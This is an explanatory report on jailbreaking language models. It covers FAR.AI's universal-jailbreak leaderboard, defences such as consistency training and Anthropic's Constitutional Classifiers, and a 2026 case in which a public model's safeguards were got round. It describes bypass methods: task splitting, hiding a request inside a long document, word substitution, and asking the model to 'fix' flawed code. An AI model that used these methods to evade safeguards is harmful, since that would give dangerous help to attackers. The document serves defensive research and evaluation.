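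Most of the techniques came from published papers, code repositories, social media and forums, and the team devised a few itself. Almost none of the techniques work alone. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says that many of the most effective ones are not technical and resemble tricks for persuading a gullible person.

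The team rewrote published attacks because providers may have patched the exact wording, and the results partly support that decision. Rewritten versions of known tricks worked hundreds of times on two models, so any patches on those models can't have covered the underlying mechanisms. But the researchers didn't run the original prompts for comparison, so it's unclear how much the patches had achieved. Some providers may not block the exact prompts either. In *Security Stress Test*, another FAR.AI evaluation, a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor.

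### Counting the variants

An attacker who uses this collection can choose any of 23 core strategies. She can include or leave out each of the 21 augmentations, which gives 2^21, or about 2.1 million, possible selections. She also has 18 choices of transform, counting the choice to use none. Leaving aside the follow-ups, the number of variants is therefore

23 × 2^21 × 18 ≈ 8.7 × 10^8,

or about 870 million, before removing combinations that don't fit together. The choice of one of the six follow-ups, or none, would multiply this by seven, to about 6.1 billion. Timm and colleagues put the number of valid variants at "over 10^8", or more than 100 million. A developer who blocked 1,000 exact variants a day would need 100,000 days, or about 274 years, to block 100 million.

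No developer would work that way, however, and one fix often blocks many variants. A filter that reliably recognised one core strategy would stop about one variant in 23. A filter that recognised one augmentation would stop half of them, because each augmentation appears in half of the variants. Blocking ten augmentations would leave about 850,000 of the original 870 million variants, and blocking all 21 would leave 414.

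Recognising a technique reliably is the hard part. The count groups all wordings of a technique together, but Shen and colleagues made blocked DAN prompts work again with simple rewording. Many augmentations, such as personas, also appear in harmless requests, so blocking them would cause false positives.

### How the team tested 1,500 variants

A program assembled 1,000 of the variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500 using techniques that tend to work in practice. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about equally.

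The researchers prepared 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for inherently harmful technical information without stating a purpose, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly stated a harmful aim. They produced the requests largely with a jailbroken DeepSeek model, and used open-weight models to rate the technical ones because commercial models often refused.

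Trying every variant on all 360 requests and all four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. The researchers therefore began with eight requests per domain, and a variant advanced in a domain only if it succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining variants on 24 other requests, again requiring success on at least half. Variants that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in the domain, and those that succeeded on at least 54 (75%) counted as universal jailbreaks. The first stage probably lost few good candidates, because a variant that works on 75% of requests would pass it about 97% of the time.

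GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, judged whether each answer complied, whether it addressed what the attacker had asked, and how many harmful details it contained from a list prepared for that request. An attack counted as successful only if the answer passed all three checks. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that researchers often used to count as a success any answer that opened with an offer to help, but newer models may sound cooperative and then leave out everything dangerous.

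Members of FAR.AI's red team also labelled 600 answers by hand. After they rechecked the disagreements, the automated scores matched their labels 89% of the time. The automated scoring counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the number of universal jailbreaks is more likely to be too low than too high. If the misses were random, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score only about 73%, below the threshold.

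### The results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert variants | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimated lower bound) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimated lower bound) |

These counts include every variant that was universal in at least one of the five domains. On Grok, 77% of the expert variants met this standard, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Experience made a variant about 12 times as likely to succeed on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini, although another red-teamer might have done better or worse.

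The red-teamer mostly relied on a small set of effective techniques and left out those that didn't help or made an attack less likely to work. This selection does not seem to have exposed new kinds of weakness, since random and expert variants did best in nearly the same domains on each model, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and domain. But most universal jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain, while many more of the expert ones worked in three or more.

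FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok, the sum of its two columns. They are distinct variants, but many rely on the same few techniques, so Grok doesn't have 448 separate flaws. A good fix for one popular augmentation could stop a large share of the jailbreaks.

The weaker models failed even though they could recognise nearly all of the requests as harmful. When the researchers asked the models to classify the 360 requests, Grok rated one as harmless and the other three models rated none as harmless. The models also refused nearly all of the requests when the researchers made them plainly. With ten tries at each request, Grok answered 15 of the 360, Gemini and GPT one each, and Claude none.

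The team also tested earlier models from three of the companies. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. In biology, expert variants produced ten universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

### Why biology was better defended

The random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four models, including the two that failed in every other domain. One likely reason is that all four companies blocked most biology requests before the model wrote anything. The table shows how often they did this to requests without a jailbreak, averaged over the two halves of the request set.

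| Model | Biology | Cyberattacks | Chemistry | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 88% | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | 0% | 39% | 6% | 0% |

Google and SpaceXAI evidently built a strong barrier for biology and did much less elsewhere. These figures don't fully explain the results, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in chemistry, although OpenAI blocked almost none of the plain chemistry requests at this stage, so its other safeguards must have stopped the attacks. SpaceXAI blocked 39% of plain chemistry requests, yet the random search still found universal jailbreaks. A filter that catches a plain request may miss the same request inside a jailbreak.

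Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that companies began with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to get ready for use. He also thinks dangerous questions are easier to identify in biology than in chemistry or cybersecurity. In chemistry, international treaties openly name the weapons agents, and the sensitive knowledge concerns manufacturing, which overlaps with ordinary industry. In cybersecurity, malicious code can look much like legitimate code, and the companies earn a lot of their money from programmers.

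Harmless questions can also trigger a broad biology safeguard. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, the system treated it as a biology question and sent it to a less capable model.

### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI calculated the $58 for Grok by dividing its spending on random search against the model by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. That implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, including the variants that failed. The figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they exclude the work of building them. They are also a poor guide to what a jailbreak would sell for.

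FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates what the $58 buys. It claims that this sum was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". According to Timm and colleagues, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology on Grok 4.5. The post also puts the cost for cyberattacks alone at $24. A single domain can cost less than the overall figure because a jailbreak that works in three domains counts in each of them but only once overall.

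An average can mislead in another way, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak. The researchers therefore also modelled an attacker who tries one variant after another and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The expected cost is roughly

price per attempt × variants tried × attempts per variant.

To save money, this attacker tries each variant on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. A variant that passes then faces a longer test, of 103 requests in all, to confirm that it is universal. The number 103 comes from a standard formula for sample sizes:

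n = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 103.

A sample of 103 attempts is enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The values 1.645 and 0.842 in the calculation correspond to a 5% risk of accepting the weaker jailbreak and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger one. If the attacker tests each variant on eight requests first, and runs the other 95 only on the one in ten that passes, the attacker needs an average of 17.5 attempts per variant.

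The cost model also raises its estimate when the successful variants resemble each other, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer independent chances than ten different ideas. Outside biology, the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak in a given domain was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without the quick first test, the estimates rose to $719 to $954 for Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The dollar amounts depend heavily on how the attacker works, but the tested models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

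FAR.AI had no successes against Claude or GPT, so it assumed roughly the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence and calculated what an attacker would have to spend at that rate. This gave the figure of over $14,200, which also appears for Grok and Gemini in biology. The figure mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched and can't show which of two unbroken models is stronger.

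The "hundredfold gap" in the press release compares this lower bound with the average of $58 for Grok, a ratio of about 245. The same comparison for Gemini gives about 51. It is fairer to use modelled costs on both sides, which gives a gap in a single domain of at least 69-fold to 139-fold for Grok and 24-fold to 46-fold for Gemini. The difference between the models is still very large, but the exact multiple deserves little weight.

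### What "none found" means

None of the 1,000 randomly drawn variants was a universal jailbreak for Claude, but some of the untested ones could be. If a share p of all variants work on Claude, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above roughly 0.3%. Among 100 million variants, that leaves room for up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks, though there may be none. Grok's rate of 6.3% would mean about six million.

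The 500 expert variants don't fit into this calculation because they weren't a random sample. They are still good evidence that Claude and GPT were much harder to break than Grok, since most of the same variants worked on Grok. The automated scoring probably didn't miss many successes. When people checked 200 answers from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they confirmed no successful jailbreak that the scoring had missed.

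The 0.3% limit also applies only to universal jailbreaks, and many attackers don't need one. Neither a narrow jailbreak nor a variant that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain would have counted as universal.

The test's largest gap is that it left out adaptive attacks. Its follow-up messages stayed the same whatever the model replied, whereas the multi-turn attackers in Cisco's test could adjust theirs. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for later because running a separate search against a live model for each one would cost too much across so many variants and requests. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Gleave thinks a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks, and Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks in every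 system they examined. Newer models seem to have a similar problem. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, tests by the security company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

The test also didn't establish how much the successful attacks would have helped a real attacker, because the scores measured how specific and relevant the answers were and nobody checked whether the instructions would work. Some earlier research found that jailbreaking made models much less accurate, by up to 92% in one mathematics experiment. More recent work at Anthropic found that this loss nearly disappears in newer models, and Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers therefore shouldn't rely on it for safety.

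The rankings may already be out of date. F5, which sells security products, later placed Grok 4.7 third on its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. F5 uses a different test, so this doesn't prove that SpaceXAI fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found, but the July result for Grok 4.5 is weak evidence about later versions.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the results. It requires that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks can reliably get a model to give usable help with the weapons and cyberattacks in the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 did not meet the standard.

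The standard is deliberately low, so a model that passes may still be insecure. Timm and colleagues included only attacks that developers can stop with publicly described defences. Several companies already use these defences, so a model that fails lacks protection that its competitors have. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. It considers a common minimum important because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

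This first version doesn't include open-weight models. Gleave says FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, but is still working out a fair standard for models whose developers can't put filters around every copy.

A company could also block these 67 techniques and still leave its model open to others. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change. It sent the full findings to the companies before publication, but removed some details from the public version.

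Developers can also use the method to improve their safeguards. A program like the one that assembled 1,000 random variants could produce millions of examples for training a model or a filter. Timm and colleagues argue that weaknesses this easy to find should be just as easy to patch, but they did not test this by training a model on one batch of variants and then attacking it with techniques it had never seen.

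## Fixes that cover whole classes of attack

FAR.AI could assemble new jailbreaks from known parts faster than any developer could block them one by one. Developers therefore need fixes that stop attacks they haven't seen yet. Researchers have made real progress on such fixes, but they can make a model less capable or block harmless requests. Testing against a fixed set of attacks can also make a weak fix look strong.

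### From one prompt to a whole subject

The quickest fix is to block a known prompt. But if the restaurant company blocks the story about the old cook, a customer can replace the cook with a ship's captain. Rewording similarly made the best DAN prompt partly effective again after OpenAI's November 2023 update.

If red-teamers get past an assistant by hiding a harmful request in a story, the company could collect a few examples, have a language model write hundreds of variants, and retrain the assistant or a filter on all of them. This approach, known as rapid response, should also cover new versions of the trick, such as a story about a ship's captain, because the variants show what such stories have in common. But somebody has to notice the trick before the company can collect examples, and training on stories does little to prepare the assistant for a request in Morse code.

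Consistency training teaches a model to answer a disguised request the same way it would answer the plain version. Developers still need some disguised requests to train on, but they don't have to define what makes a disguise suspicious. If the training generalises well, a model that refuses a harmful request when it is asked plainly will also refuse it in any disguise.

A safeguard classifier can check for a forbidden subject regardless of how the request is disguised, though it fails when it can't decipher the answer, such as when the customer has told the assistant to use a code. A developer can also add a classifier without retraining the model, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak in June 2026.

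### How consistency training works

Models usually refuse a plainly worded harmful request, so a model's own answer to the plain request can serve as the correct answer to a disguised version. Researchers first used this idea to stop models from agreeing with a user's mistaken hints, and Irpan and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks in 2025. Two studies led by researchers at New York University tested newer versions in May 2026.

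In the older version, the developer records the model's refusal of each plain request and trains the model to reply to the disguised request with the same text. This is close to ordinary retraining on examples. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that it tends to make a model memorise the surface form of the examples.

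In their own version, the model writes a fresh answer to the disguised request at every step of training. A frozen copy of the original model, which receives only the plain request, then scores each token of that answer. For the token y at position t, the training uses the difference

δ = log p(y | disguised request) − log q(y | plain request),

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to the token and q is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. Both also depend on the answer so far. Suppose the assistant starts the old cook's dialogue with a word to which it gives a probability of 0.5. The frozen copy, which has received a blunt demand for the recipe, gives the same word a probability of 0.001. Then δ is log 500, or about 6.2, and training makes that word much less likely. If both models give the opening of an apology about the same probability, δ is close to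 zero and little changes. The model thus trains on its current mistakes instead of on refusals recorded beforehand.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) describes a training method that compares activations instead of words. A plain request and its disguised version may have no wording in common, but both end with the same few formatting tokens, typically about six, that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The training pulls the activations at those tokens, in every layer, towards the values they had in the original model after the plain request. The developer doesn't have to supply any answers, which saves compute when training reasoning models, since they may write thousands of tokens before they answer.

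### Fixed and adaptive attacks compared

Both studies took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and used half for training and half for testing. The disguises were role play and invented scenarios, many from data that Peng and colleagues released in 2024 with their work on rapid response. In the fixed test, each request came with one prepared disguise.

For the adaptive test, the researchers trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to attack each defended model. It practised on 15 of the test requests and then had up to 40 attempts at each of the others, in eight sessions of five. Within a session, it could use the target's replies and their scores to improve its next attempt. The researchers counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded.

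The table shows the share of requests on which attacks succeeded, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first three rows come from Han and colleagues, whose newer method is the on-policy one. The other five come from Shah and colleagues, whose newer method uses activations.

| Model and newer method | Older method, fixed attacks | Older method, adaptive attacks | Newer method, fixed attacks | Newer method, adaptive attacks |
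|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 16.9% (10.3–26.3) | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 0.0% (0.0–4.4) |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 4.1% (1.6–10.0) | 12.0% (6.7–20.8) | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 1.2% (0.2–6.5) |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 0.0% (0.0–3.9) | 0.0% (0.0–4.4) | 1.1% (0.2–5.8) | 0.0% (0.0–4.4) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, activations | 51.0% (41.3–60.7) | 36% (27–46) | 2.4% (0.7–7.7) | 14% (8–22) |
| Qwen3-8B, activations | 18.4% (12.0–27.2) | 30% (22–40) | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 0% (0–4) |
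| gpt-oss-20b, activations | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 1% (0–6) | 4.5% (1.8–10.8) | 1% (0–6) |
| Gemma 4 E4B, activations | 14.3% (8.7–22.6) | 57% (53–61) | 11.2% (6.4–19.0) | 33% (29–37) |
| Phi-4-reasoning, activations | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 15.3% (9–24) | 1.0% (0.2–5.5) | 0% (0–4) |

Before this training, adaptive attacks succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests, so even the older method helped a great deal. The newer methods kept the success rate of adaptive attacks to about 1% in six of the eight rows. Gemma 4, an open Google model, remained clearly vulnerable. A measured rate of 0% is still compatible with a true rate of around 4%.

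The older method's results show how misleading a fixed test can be. On Phi-4-reasoning, the method stopped every prepared attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 15.3% of requests. Some of this increase may come from having 40 tries instead of one, and neither study separated that effect from the effect of adapting. Rows from different studies also aren't directly comparable, because Han and colleagues used a stricter standard for counting an answer as harmful.

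Shah and colleagues also tested whether activation training affected more than the first words of an answer. They replaced a model's written reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had concluded that it should comply. The activation-trained models still refused at least 98% of the time. On Qwen3-8B, they also supplied the first sentence of a harmful answer, and the model refused all 82 requests. Llama 2's safety training, by contrast, often failed once an attacker supplied a few words of the answer.

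These results cover one broad class of attacks. The adaptive attacker started from role-play examples much like those in the training data, and neither study tested encoded requests or computed strings as jailbreaks. The attacker was also a small model, so an experienced person might do better. Consistency training can do little against task splitting, because the model has no reason to refuse the plain version of each innocent-looking part.

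### What the training cost

In Han and colleagues' study, the older method got a perfect score on gpt-oss-20b because its training left the model hardly able to answer anything, and so unlikely to give useful answers to harmful requests. The model's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 62.6% to 3.5%, and its score on mathematics problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%.

On-policy training preserved most of that model's ability, with scores of 57.6% and 88.4%. The paper's title calls the loss "minimal", but Qwen3-8B fell from 57.1% to 37.9% on the science questions and from 80.8% to 59.2% in mathematics.

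Shah and colleagues added 100 ordinary requests to the training to limit such damage. Activation training still lowered each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by about 3 to 8 percentage points. The older method lowered scores by less than 3 points, so the extra protection came with some loss of ability.

### Harmless requests close to a repair

A broad test like MMLU can miss the damage a repair does to the model's answers to similar requests. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 cases in which an open model gave a usable answer to a harmful request, 50 for each of eight models. To test a repair, they had a language model write 29 requests related to each case. Nineteen were rewordings, translations or misspellings of the harmful request, which a good repair should also stop. The other ten were harmless, five with the same structure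 as the harmful request and five with the same alarming words.

If the original request was for the story about the old cook, a harmless request with the same structure might ask for a story about an old carpenter who teaches an apprentice to hang a door. A harmless request that uses the same words might ask about the history of soup. The restaurant's assistant should answer both after the company repairs it.

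The researchers tried four repairs on four small models. All four repairs used activation steering, which pushes a model's activations towards refusal while it runs, without changing its weights. With one method on Llama 3.1, the share of harmless related requests that the model didn't refuse fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have missed this drop, because the MMLU score barely changed, from 68.28% to 68.21%.

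The crudest method pushed the model towards refusal on every request. With it, Gemma 3 answered only 28.4% of the harmless related requests, down from 98.8%. A more selective method worked at least as well against harmful rewordings, and Gemma 3 still answered 86.7% of the harmless requests.

Some repairs were much more precise. On Qwen2.5, AlphaSteer raised refusals of the harmful versions from 40.1% to 92.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.4% to 5.8%. On Llama 3.1, however, it made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests, mostly those with a similar structure, so developers have to check a repair again on each model.

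Canesse and colleagues didn't test retraining or prompt blocking, so their figures don't show how much damage those repairs do. But a developer could check any repair with the same kinds of related requests. The restaurant could simply keep a list of ordinary questions about soups and stories and ask them after every change.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are safeguard classifiers trained from a written list of rules called a constitution (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The constitution describes content to block and similar content to allow. For example, its rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Listing what to allow reduces false positives.

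A language model with no refusal training writes requests for every category on the list and then answers them. Another model removes any refusals. Programs then translate and reword the examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks, often several at once. A language model also invents new attacks, including some that take several turns, from descriptions of known techniques. Finally, the researchers add a large collection of harmless text and train the classifiers to tell harmful from harmless examples.

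If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples, which makes it easier to retrain the classifiers quickly. Training on a range of disguises also helps the classifiers generalise. In the researchers' tests, classifiers trained on more kinds of disguise generally caught more attacks.

The 2025 system used two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the model's answer while the model was writing it. At every token, the answer classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. During training, the researchers gradually replaced this estimate with the highest one so far:

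score at token t = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ).

This matches how the system works in use. It stops the answer once an estimate crosses the limit, and a lower estimate later can't undo that.

### The 2025 bounty

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered them up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed and let them revise their submissions.

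The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). An answer passed if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unrestricted model's answer. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unrestricted model gave, no report passed on more than five.

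Whether this means that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends partly on the definition. FAR.AI's would require success on eight of the ten questions, and some of the nine best reports may have met that threshold at the lower level of detail. But many of the best-scoring attacks exploited the scoring. Participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or got very long answers that happened to mention many of the expected terms.

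One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak because of a fault outside the classifiers. The software could send the user up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier flagged an answer, and a delay like that makes even a good classifier much less useful.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper and less strict version to protect against requests about chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically assembled jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. It raised refusals in 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version's false-positive rate is tolerable, but the bounty participants never attacked it, so the paper's strong human testing covers only the prototype.

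### The January 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* first describes further attacks on a system that had separate classifiers for requests and answers. Testers got past it mainly by scattering the parts of a harmful request through a long harmless document and having the model put them together, or by having the model replace sensitive words with innocent ones. A customer might similarly tell the cooking assistant to call each ingredient by the name of a musical instrument, so that a classifier that checks only the answer would get what looks like a paragraph about an orchestra.

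Four of the serious weaknesses that testers found in this older system worked on all eight target questions, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. Such attacks can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% when the researchers put the questions through two of the attacks. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find other versions that harm the answers less.

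The exchange classifier, which evaluates an answer together with the request, made disguised answers easier to recognise but needed 50% more computing power than the older system. To reduce this, Anthropic first tried a small classifier that checked everything and a larger one that checked only suspicious cases. It then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' example with Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

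Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation, while the probe has to give a score at every token. An answer that starts by explaining how to make stock could lead to the secret soup recipe or to an ordinary cooking lesson. If the training counted errors equally at every token, the probe would learn to give such openings a score halfway between harmful and harmless. The researchers therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to get z, and weight the error at token t by

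w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)),

where the sum runs over all scored positions s in the conversation. Tokens that look harmless get little weight, so the probe can treat the stock as innocent even if the recipe follows. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a lot of weight, which teaches the probe to avoid false positives.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For these conversations, the system makes its decision from a combined score:

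combined score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination is more accurate than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
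| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The compute figures in the table are relative to the older classifiers, not to the model they protect. If those classifiers added about a quarter to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the new system adds less than 1%.

The final system refused 0.05% of requests during a month of trials on real traffic. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate was lower. The researchers compare the refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which overstates the improvement, because the older system refused only 0.073% in their own comparison. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

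Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unprotected model. One weakness is too few to rank the newer systems. The same number of attempts would be expected to produce about 1.8 at the exchange classifier's rate and about 3.7 at the oldest system's. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between tests, so the difference in rates may partly reflect how the testers worked.

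### Testing a defence against people who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* found in October 2025 that published defences that worked against fixed attacks often failed against attacks adapted to them. Shah and colleagues saw the same thing with activation training against prompt injection. Fixed attacks from one standard collection succeeded against the trained Qwen3-8B 0.7% of the time. An attacker trained against the defended model and given eight tries at each example succeeded on 59.3% of examples from the same collection.

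A developer should therefore treat a good result on a fixed set of attacks as a minimum. A stronger test lets attackers learn how the defence works and revise their attacks after each failure. The developer should also report how many attempts the attackers made and how long they worked, since a defence that withstands ten attempts may not withstand a thousand. The developer should measure false positives and ability on the same version that the attackers tested. Otherwise, the developer could report the robustness of a version that refuses 44% of its traffic and the convenience of one that refuses almost nothing, as if both results came from the same system.

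Even a large adaptive test can miss a universal jailbreak that better attackers can find. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to Anthropic's system with a small and a larger classifier, and found no attack that answered all the target questions in enough detail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and help from automated search. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the final system, but they sent it only about a third as many queries, so one could still exist.

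Safeguards have still become much harder for experts to bypass. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies, who works at the institute, reports a similar increase in the time needed for some models, from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The protection was uneven, however. Testers needed 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

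The institute found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the progress to developers' investment in safeguards, which suggests that they can't simply wait for smarter models to solve the problem.

The institute's experts later needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that these requests included multi-turn tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

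FAR.AI's static variants, by contrast, produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The two teams used different requests and may have tested different versions of the safeguards, but their results fit the pattern that experts who can adapt find weaknesses that prepared attacks miss. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after the institute's discovery, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

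## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model at the time, to do security work that its classifiers normally blocked. Three days after the model's release, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on it. The order led Anthropic to cut off every user until 1 July, and the company had to patch the jailbreak while the model was offline. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and each had some reason for its view.

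### The release on 9 June

Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy its abilities into rival models. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

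In testing, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them using 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Bounty participants spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic warned at launch that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, but it hoped to make them so slow and costly to develop that it could catch attackers before they did much damage.

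Pliny the Liberator, a red-teamer known for breaking new models soon after release, claimed a jailbreak almost at once and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company also said Pliny had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses.

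Part of this dispute is about definitions. Anthropic counts something as a true jailbreak only if it gets past the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Most studies of DAN and its successors would have counted any prompt that overcame the model's refusals as a jailbreak. Pliny may therefore have found a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but the screenshots are weak evidence that the classifiers failed.

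### What the Amazon technique unlocked

A separate finding led to the export controls. Much of what is publicly known about it comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has long experience with programmes for reporting software flaws. Anthropic gave her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

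The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known security flaws and wrote some new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems. But when they asked it to repair the code, without asking for a security review, it wrote the repairs. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked, which took several steps and some manual work.

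A customer of the restaurant could do something similar by bringing in her own failed attempt at the house soup and asking what went wrong. Even if the assistant never stated the recipe, its corrections would reveal parts of it. Similarly, Fable 5 had to find a security flaw before it could repair it. As Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*, an attacker could therefore use the same process to find weaknesses in someone else's software.

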